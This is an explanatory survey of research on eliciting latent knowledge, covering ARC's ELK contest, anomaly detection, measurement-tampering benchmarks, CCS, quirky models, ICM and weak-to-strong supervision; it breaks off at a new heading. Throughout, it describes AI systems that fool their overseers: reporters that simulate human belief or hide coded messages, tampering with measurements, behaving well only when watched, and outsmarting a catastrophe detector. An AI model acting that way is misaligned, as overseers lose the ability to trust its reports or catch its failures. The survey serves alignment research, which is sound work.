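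Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door. Its user considers the person she would be tomorrow in each case and asks narrow questions about both. If one of them has missed a meal and the other has eaten, she prefers the second. She compares all the possible people in the futures the AI is considering in this way, and picks her favourite as a delegate. The delegate is usually a version of herself, but she may pick someone else, for instance if she is about to die. The delegate then picks another delegate in the same way, and so on:

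$$H_0 \to H_1 \to H_2 \to \dots \to H_{\text{limit}}$$

The AI predicts all these choices and takes the action it expects the last delegate to like best. Today's user judges only what happens to people over about a day, while later delegates have had time to form opinions about the distant future.

The scheme assumes that it's relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complicated plans to acquire influence on their behalf. It also assumes that people accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Both the AI and the people must be capable of basic reasoning about the situation, at least as complex as the paper's.

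Small errors at each step in the chain of delegates could still add up to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people always make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hope their later selves will judge well. They add that it's not at all clear whether this process ends well, with or without AI.

The comparison with ordinary life is reasonable for the human errors, but the scheme also relies on an AI's predictions of what people would say. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that those predictions probably won't be detailed, but that an AI can do well enough by keeping people safe and gaining influence that future people can use, since a rival AI pursuing its own goals would have to plan for its future copies in much the same way.

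An AI might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to give them good options. To remove this incentive, the people who evaluate a future must not live in it. People in another possible future would evaluate it by asking the AI narrow questions about it.

### Manipulation that narrow questions miss

Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation can't reveal subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to her, so no narrow question reveals the cause. If the AI judges outcomes by her considered opinion, it will conclude that she wants paperclips.

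"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes a way to detect this without identifying the manipulation. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among the many she might see. If nearly all of her possible future selves think a paperclip world is bad, the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees. To apply this to a rival's manipulation, the AI has to work out what would have happened if the rival had acted differently. According to the paper, this may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation.

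The majority of a person's possible future selves can also be wrong. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, most of those selves would be mad, and the AI would treat the sane ones as the exception. The authors would therefore favour conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. The AI must then judge which changes to people's surroundings could affect their thinking, although the authors expect cautious and fairly simple reasoning to be enough.

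### What the 2022 prize entries relied on

The Alignment Research Center offered up to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample already published, so that the organisers would have to assume something new about the world to break it, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It awarded no more than $20,000 for any one proposal. In the first round, it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

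The organisers then published a further counterexample to each family of winning ideas.

| Winning idea | Why it might favour honesty | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI do a task | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter encodes messages in details people can't check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | A simulated person's verdict flips abruptly once a fake becomes undetectable | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
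| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter uses | Honest answers don't require the whole predicted video | Sometimes it takes less information to know what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression removes the detail needed to guess what people will believe | The best compression may itself simulate a person |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check the other answers | An honest reporter's answers should change together in a sensible way | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction and describes what a person would expect |
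| Train reporters for a series of gradually more complex predictors | Each small update should preserve honesty | A predictor may develop a completely new way of predicting, for which simulating people is simpler |
| Let the predictor hand work to an AI that reasons as people do | Only an honest description should get useful work back | The predictor describes a fictional scene that makes the AI do some other calculation it needs |

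These entries were mostly attempts to change which reporter training favours when the labels can't distinguish the two. They still used human labels, and the fifth also needed a person to judge whether the altered answers were plausible.

Other entries relied on human judgment more openly. One suggestion was to train on a series of increasingly careful judges and hope the model extrapolates to the truth. The organisers objected that the model might learn to imitate one very careful judge who still misses some tampering. Another suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers help a person predict the footage. But a human simulator does well at this, because its answers assume the world works as that person expects.

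Training in a simulated world could provide ground truth without a human judge, but the simulation would have to resemble reality closely, and building one by machine learning would mean eliciting latent knowledge from the simulator too. The Alignment Research Center relied on arguments to choose the winners of its contest for proposed solutions. It acknowledges that this involved many "fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

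### Trusted cases instead of labels

A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes eliciting latent knowledge as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. After the contest, the organisation moved to a more mathematical approach based on *heuristic arguments*. These estimate a quantity from a system's structure, assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong and need revising. The Alignment Research Center announced its paper on these arguments, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, as work on an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

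In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, people collect reference cases in which they trust that the diamond appears on screen because it's in the vault. Researchers then look for an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond in those cases. When the AI proposes a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted diamond, and treat the plan as suspect if it doesn't. The method still relies on human judgment to select the reference cases. If an undetected theft gets into the set, the explanation may cover theft as well, and similar thefts would then pass the test.

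A related experimental problem is *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system manipulates the measurements people use to judge its work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. A detector must distinguish real successes from tampering in cases where every measurement is positive. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the maximum possible performance. Because the researchers built the datasets, they had the ground truth that a user of such a detector would lack.

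The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He speaks only for himself and says many colleagues remain optimistic.

### The Alignment Research Center's programme in 2026

The organisation now works mainly on predicting how often a model will do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a model $M$ and a *catastrophe detector* $C$, which gives an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the chance of catastrophe over a range of inputs $D$:

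$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$$

Developers would search for inputs that make this number large, while training the model to make it small. The usual way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this is impractical for very rare ones. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, estimating its probability by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, then multiply the results.

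The organisation's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it cannot rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator that started with an estimate of 0 would update its total only for those hundred inputs, so its estimate would barely change until it had an explanation for the pattern. This restriction is meant to help with a model that behaves well whenever it is observed.

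People would not read these explanations, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. A second algorithm would produce them while tracking the network's training, and the estimator would use them without checking them. The researchers consider this safe because a full solution would guarantee accuracy, at least on average over the randomness of training. They still have no formal definition of "mechanistic" and rely on their own strong opinions about which methods qualify.

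So far the results concern networks much simpler than a language model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, plain networks built from successive layers of units. The method carries statistical summaries, such as means and correlations, from one layer to the next, and beats sampling in theory and in experiments. But these networks have random weights, as networks do before training, so they haven't learned anything. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center also reported partial progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. It has since opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest for better algorithms for random networks.

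The researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of describing a network's structure and using the description in an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, are also difficult because nobody can deduce from first principles how common each kind is. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn these frequencies from samples. Unlike the model, which training may have shaped to fool people, the world's inputs have not been shaped to do so, except where data is deliberately poisoned.

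Even a perfect estimator would only measure what the catastrophe detector counts as a catastrophe. One suggested detector is a group of GPT-5 models that investigate each output for anything suspicious. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter model could fool such a detector, but mostly sets that problem aside. On the broader question of what to align a model to, the Alignment Research Center researcher favours a modest version of the 2021 scheme, in which an AI keeps its user safe under her current preferences and leaves hard questions to her future self. He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects it will be years before anyone can test methods for it.

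## Experiments that look for truth inside a model without labels

A reporter trained on human labels can learn to imitate the people who supply them. Some researchers have therefore searched a model's activations, without using labels, for something with the properties that truth must have. If a model represents a claim as true, for instance, it should represent the opposite claim as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

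### Contrast-consistent search

The method needs only a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run a language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. The two sets of activations differ partly because the last word differs and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, they average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each "Yes" text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts.

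A probe turns the adjusted activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, training looks for the probe that makes this loss smallest on average:

$$L = \left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. The second term is not enough alone, because a probe could bring it to zero by calling every text false.

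Suppose $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The method estimates the chance that the answer is "yes" by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85. If the two values are swapped, the first term is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and the second is still 0.04. The loss is still 0.05, but the estimate is 0.15. A probe that gets every answer right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong, so something outside the method must determine which end of the scale is "true".

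Burns and colleagues scored each probe against the correct answers twice, once with each of its two sides taken to mean "true", and kept the better score, so no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to determine in principle which side means "true" without labels, using statements joined by "and".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS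 did not find.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to get the models to continue the pattern. Most did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was apparently detecting something that the wrong examples had not changed.

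### Other features that satisfy the same loss

The case for CCS assumes that few features of a model other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe's answers have nothing to do with the truth.

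Their second theorem extends this to probes with an imperfect loss. Take any probe and any list of answers, however arbitrary. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, replace each of its two probabilities with one minus that probability. The probe now gives the answers on the list, and its loss hasn't changed. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss. In the original, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because the second term favours low probabilities for no good reason.)

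The theorems do not show that training will find such probes, or that a simple probe can represent them. That depends on inductive bias, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS could sort film reviews into positive and negative fairly well at first. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated the reviews by the added word.

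This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same added word. An online *Discussion* of the paper explains that the probe detects how "positive" or "negative" is combined with the added word. It gives one value to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and the opposite value to the other two combinations. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" texts, but doesn't remove the combination.

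The next experiment tested the effect of opinions, which, unlike random mentions of bananas, do appear in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave an opinion of each review that the researchers had randomly assigned to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A model further trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all, since checking whether two words in the text match could produce the same result.

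They then left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The probes did well on every other topic, so the method hadn't failed altogether. Two simpler label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic here.

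One of those simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the activations vary most, ignoring logical consistency. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would explain. The logical structure in the CCS loss therefore seems to matter less than the paired statements do, and both methods tend to find the most *salient feature*, the property that the model represents most strongly, which may or may not be truth.

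In all these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels still worked well. The truth was present in the activations but hard to pick out without labels.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to exclude probes that detect random words, but not probes that track someone's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. A probe that found one of these sets would be a human simulator. Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass the consistency test, so people could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be many. Elsewhere, they give a 70% probability that consistency-based methods in general won't be directly helpful, based on a poll of five of the paper's authors.

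### Models trained to answer wrongly

A random word in a prompt is an artificial obstacle, and it would be more useful to know whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that outputs something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

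Most of the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check answers to easy questions but can't check the hard ones or trust the model on them. Each probe was measured by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers averaged 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87. The table shows what fraction of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 each method closed.

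| Method | Training examples | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels, on paired statements | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS, without labels | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA, without labels | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, without labels | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| PCA, without labels | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The probe with labels recovered even more of the gap, 89%, when the researchers trained and tested it on questions of all difficulties. The model still encoded the correct answer in contexts where its output was wrong.

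The label-free methods performed fairly well only after the researchers had selected examples on which the model was truthful. CCS lost most of its value on the mixed set, the setting in which Mallen and colleagues say the methods were meant to work. Even then, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which direction meant "true". That decision is only one bit of information, but it can greatly affect the score. Earlier work had found that some probes with random weights scored well once someone chose their direction correctly.

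Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They used Alice's easy questions to describe the normal pattern of probe outputs across the model's layers, then flagged departures from it. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 and needed no examples of wrong answers.

The main reservation about these experiments is that the researchers taught each model both right and wrong answers, using a name to signal which to give. They did not train these "quirky" models to conceal anything, unlike the secret-keeping models that auditors have studied.

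### Labels that the model can predict from one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a whole set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen and colleagues give each possible set of labels $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

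The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each example $x_i$, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and estimates the probability of the label $y_i$. The sum is high when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognises. But the labels are also easy to predict if every example is labelled "true", so the score includes a penalty for contradictions. $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and this penalty.

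Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. The *logical consistency* rule forbids giving a claim and its reverse the same label, but it would allow "honesty is more harmless" and "cheating is more harmless" to both be labelled true. The model predicts that combination poorly because no single idea of harmlessness produces it. Reversing every correct label would also produce a coherent pattern, but the model assigns that pattern a lower probability given the word "harmless". In ICM, the wording of the claims therefore serves the same purpose as the choice of direction for a probe.

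Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label the model considers most likely in light of the rest.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount $d$, it keeps the change anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

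The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines, which lets the search escape from a bad start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. When the researchers started from labels that were all wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

They then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of models trained on supplied labels.

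| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

For Alpaca, one person labeled each training example, and each test label was the majority verdict of four people. ICM therefore beat individual human judgments at predicting a group's verdict, but this doesn't show that it is right where people are wrong.

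The blog task is better evidence on that point. People who judged pairs of posts were right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. The researchers could measure success only because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which provided a ground truth independent of the judges. Such a record is unusual for a task that people do badly.

### How much the benchmarks demand

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods often come close to matching correct labels, which makes matching them less impressive. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of what several correctly labelled examples achieved. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training a model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on correct labels. With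 more than ten times as much data, performance with correct labels rose by about 10 points, while the simple methods improved less or collapsed. The researchers did not test whether ICM would also fall behind.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM, and other researchers had told them of similar problems. Using the published code and settings on Alpaca, they saw label accuracy rise to about 75% and then collapse to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping the search at its peak would require correct labels, which a user of a label-free method doesn't have.

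Shrivastava and colleagues found a more specific flaw in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule requires some answers to a question to receive the same label, and which answers these are comes from the answer key. If the model can easily tell that one answer is false, the rule can then force it to label others false too, even ones it was unsure about. So the claim that ICM uses no external labels isn't quite accurate for TruthfulQA, and some of its 90.9% score there may come from this leak. The Alpaca rule doesn't have this flaw, because it only prevents two responses from each being labelled better than the other.

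### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a commercial-scale model. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

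Those scores came from a reward model from Claude 4 Opus, so they show that the two assistants were about equally good as measured by that model. Among the reward models themselves, with 5,000 examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. The first version of the paper, published by Anthropic, used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

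To test a case where ICM should fail, the researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The prompt asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem was different, and nothing in the data or the prompt indicated that the sun mattered. ICM can only elicit a concept that is already salient to the model. If a company's definition of "harmless" differs from the model's concept, ICM will produce labels that fit the model's concept, and they will be just as consistent.

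### Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

The usual benchmarks have features that help label-free methods but that real tasks may lack. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when truth is not the most salient feature, when nearly all the training examples have the same answer, and when some questions have no definite answer. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model. Instead of ICM, they tested *bootstrapping*, which needs much less computation and uses a model's answers from one round as examples in its prompt for the next.

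They first added distractions to maths problems. When the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's view was presumably more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

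Other tests used naturally occurring features. The researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, and checked whether the predictions followed the facts or the statements' political leaning. They also asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, and checked whether the predictions followed the sexual content or the comments' general toxicity.

Their data on malicious commands came from simulated computer administration tasks. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and a detector had to rank the safe sequences above those that downloaded and ran malware. The last column of the table gives the AUROC after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

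| Method | Asked about political facts, followed | Asked about sexual explicitness, followed | Finding malicious commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, or a single PCA probe | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | At most 0.75 |
| Bootstrapping | Political leaning | Mostly explicitness | At most 0.75 |
| Probe trained on easy labelled cases | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | 0.87 (larger model), 0.67 (smaller) |
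| CCS combined with easy labelled cases | Political leaning | Toxicity at least as much | At most 0.75 |
| Many PCA probes combined | Mostly the facts | Toxicity at least as much | At most 0.75 |

The probe trained on easy cases had an advantage in the last column because its labels came from a different task and it never used the unbalanced set. Even the scores on balanced data were fairly low, partly because the detectors responded to features such as length. Another possible shortcut was that 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, included commands written by a weaker model.

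Unbalanced training data should cause problems. If every claim is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Canavan and colleagues describe this problem in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work. Yet on maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, which the researchers call surprising. Both methods did much worse with only correct solutions. Burns and colleagues had avoided the issue by balancing their datasets, which required the correct labels.

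For questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

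where $G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for the scores on politics, Var for how widely the scores spread, and $\mu$ for their average. The result is close to 100% when only the maths scores vary and 50% when the two sets of scores look alike. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none that lacked labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS tended to separate maths from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

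Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train on easy labelled questions and hard unlabelled ones together, hoping the easy labels would exclude misleading features. The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, since one of the other features might be truth even if the strongest was not. They weighted the probes either by whether they agreed with the rest or by how well they did on easy labelled questions. Combining PCA probes worked on the political statements, where every other method failed, but not on the online comments. No method did well on every challenge. The study did not cover methods that retrain the whole model, so ICM in its original form might do better or worse.

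### The judgments that remain

People name the concept in the prompt, and even seemingly incidental wording can affect the results. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues raised the accuracy of label-free methods on Chinchilla by adding an instruction to interpret questions literally. They could tell that this prompt was better because they had the answers, without which nobody knows which prompt best elicits a model's knowledge. In the tests on political statements, most methods still followed political leaning when the prompt plainly asked for factual correctness.

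The consistency rule that people supply is often very safe, such as the rule that two different numerical answers to a sum can't both be correct. But the leak in TruthfulQA shows that such a rule can carry a lot of information. For probes, someone must also choose which direction means "true" and which layer to examine. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and they used correct labels to choose the direction of the label-free probes.

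Unlabeled training data still contains human judgment. Lao (2026) makes this argument about computer vision in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*. Photographers choose what to centre in a picture, and dataset makers choose which pictures to include. A model trained on these pictures may seem to have discovered objects by itself, although people had already framed them. Lao acknowledges that geometry and motion also give images structure, and asks researchers to state which assumptions their data and training objectives contain.

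The same reasoning applies to language models, because they are trained mostly on text that people wrote and others selected. This is why ICM can elicit concepts such as harmlessness, and why widespread human errors may be just as easy to elicit. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect simple label-free methods to extract superhuman knowledge, because such methods may fail where people's mistaken beliefs are consistent and salient.

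Wen and colleagues still want people to check that a model has understood its instructions as intended, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels are not an easy alternative, because nobody has a well-defined procedure for finding out what a model knows rather than what people think it knows.

All the accuracy figures above depend on test answers that came from people, records or other models. Tasks beyond human ability lack such answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that if developers used a label-free method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the method's failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but somebody still has to judge whether the test resembles a task whose answers nobody can check.

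## Experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one

Developers who have only flawed labels can also train on them and hope that the model does not learn the flaws. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having small language models supervise large ones. (Collin Burns, the first author, had also led the work on contrast-consistent search.)

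### A small model in place of a person

A direct test of whether people can supervise a model more capable than themselves would need such a model and a way for people to find out whether it was right. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers. The experiments are also quick because they need no human labellers.

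For each task the researchers trained three models:

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model trained on correct labels for half of the data. It then labels the other half, making mistakes.
2. The *strong student* is a large model trained on those weak labels.
3. The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

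$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

Burns and colleagues reason that a student trained to copy its supervisor can outperform it because a large model already represents many of the things people want to ask about. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, should have some idea of whether the code does what the user wanted. The supervisor then only has to indicate which concept is wanted. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, puts this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because the rules of thumb also explain the supervisor's mistakes, but the student may start with a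 strong enough prior in favour of the truth to settle on it anyway. Eliciting latent knowledge relies on inductive bias in the same way, and a student that learns the rules of thumb instead is a human simulator with a small model in place of the human.

### The first results

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation varied by a factor of about ten million. The models answered yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language datasets, found the best next move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

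| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most effective improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Passing labels up a chain of intermediate models |
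| Human preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size on the language tasks but fell in chess, which is the wrong direction for a method meant to work when the gap between supervisor and student is very large. Chess students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. In the preference task, an answer counted as correct if it matched a person's choice, so PGR there measures agreement with human raters.

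OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says that a GPT-2-level model can elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities, bringing GPT-4's performance close to GPT-3.5's. The paper supports this for the language tasks when the confidence loss is used. It calls the methods proofs of concept and doesn't recommend deploying them. It concludes that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

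### Letting the student disagree

The *confidence loss* rewards the student for holding to its own answer when it differs from the supervisor's. Weak labels here are probabilities. If $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, the loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

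Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain training moves the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves slightly further towards "yes". This helps when the student is right, but it reinforces the student's mistakes just as readily.

The threshold also relies on a little outside information. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counts as "yes", because half the answers in their balanced datasets were "yes". Setting it this way usually made little difference but mattered a good deal in a few cases. For unbalanced datasets, they suggest estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions.

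EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two open models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). Every model was already near perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on the other 21. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of those 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The 2023 results also show little benefit for models of about these sizes, so this isn't quite a failed replication. EleutherAI also tried relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels, and deleting labels that conflicted with a probe's predictions, but neither helped consistently.

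### Mistakes that are easy to copy

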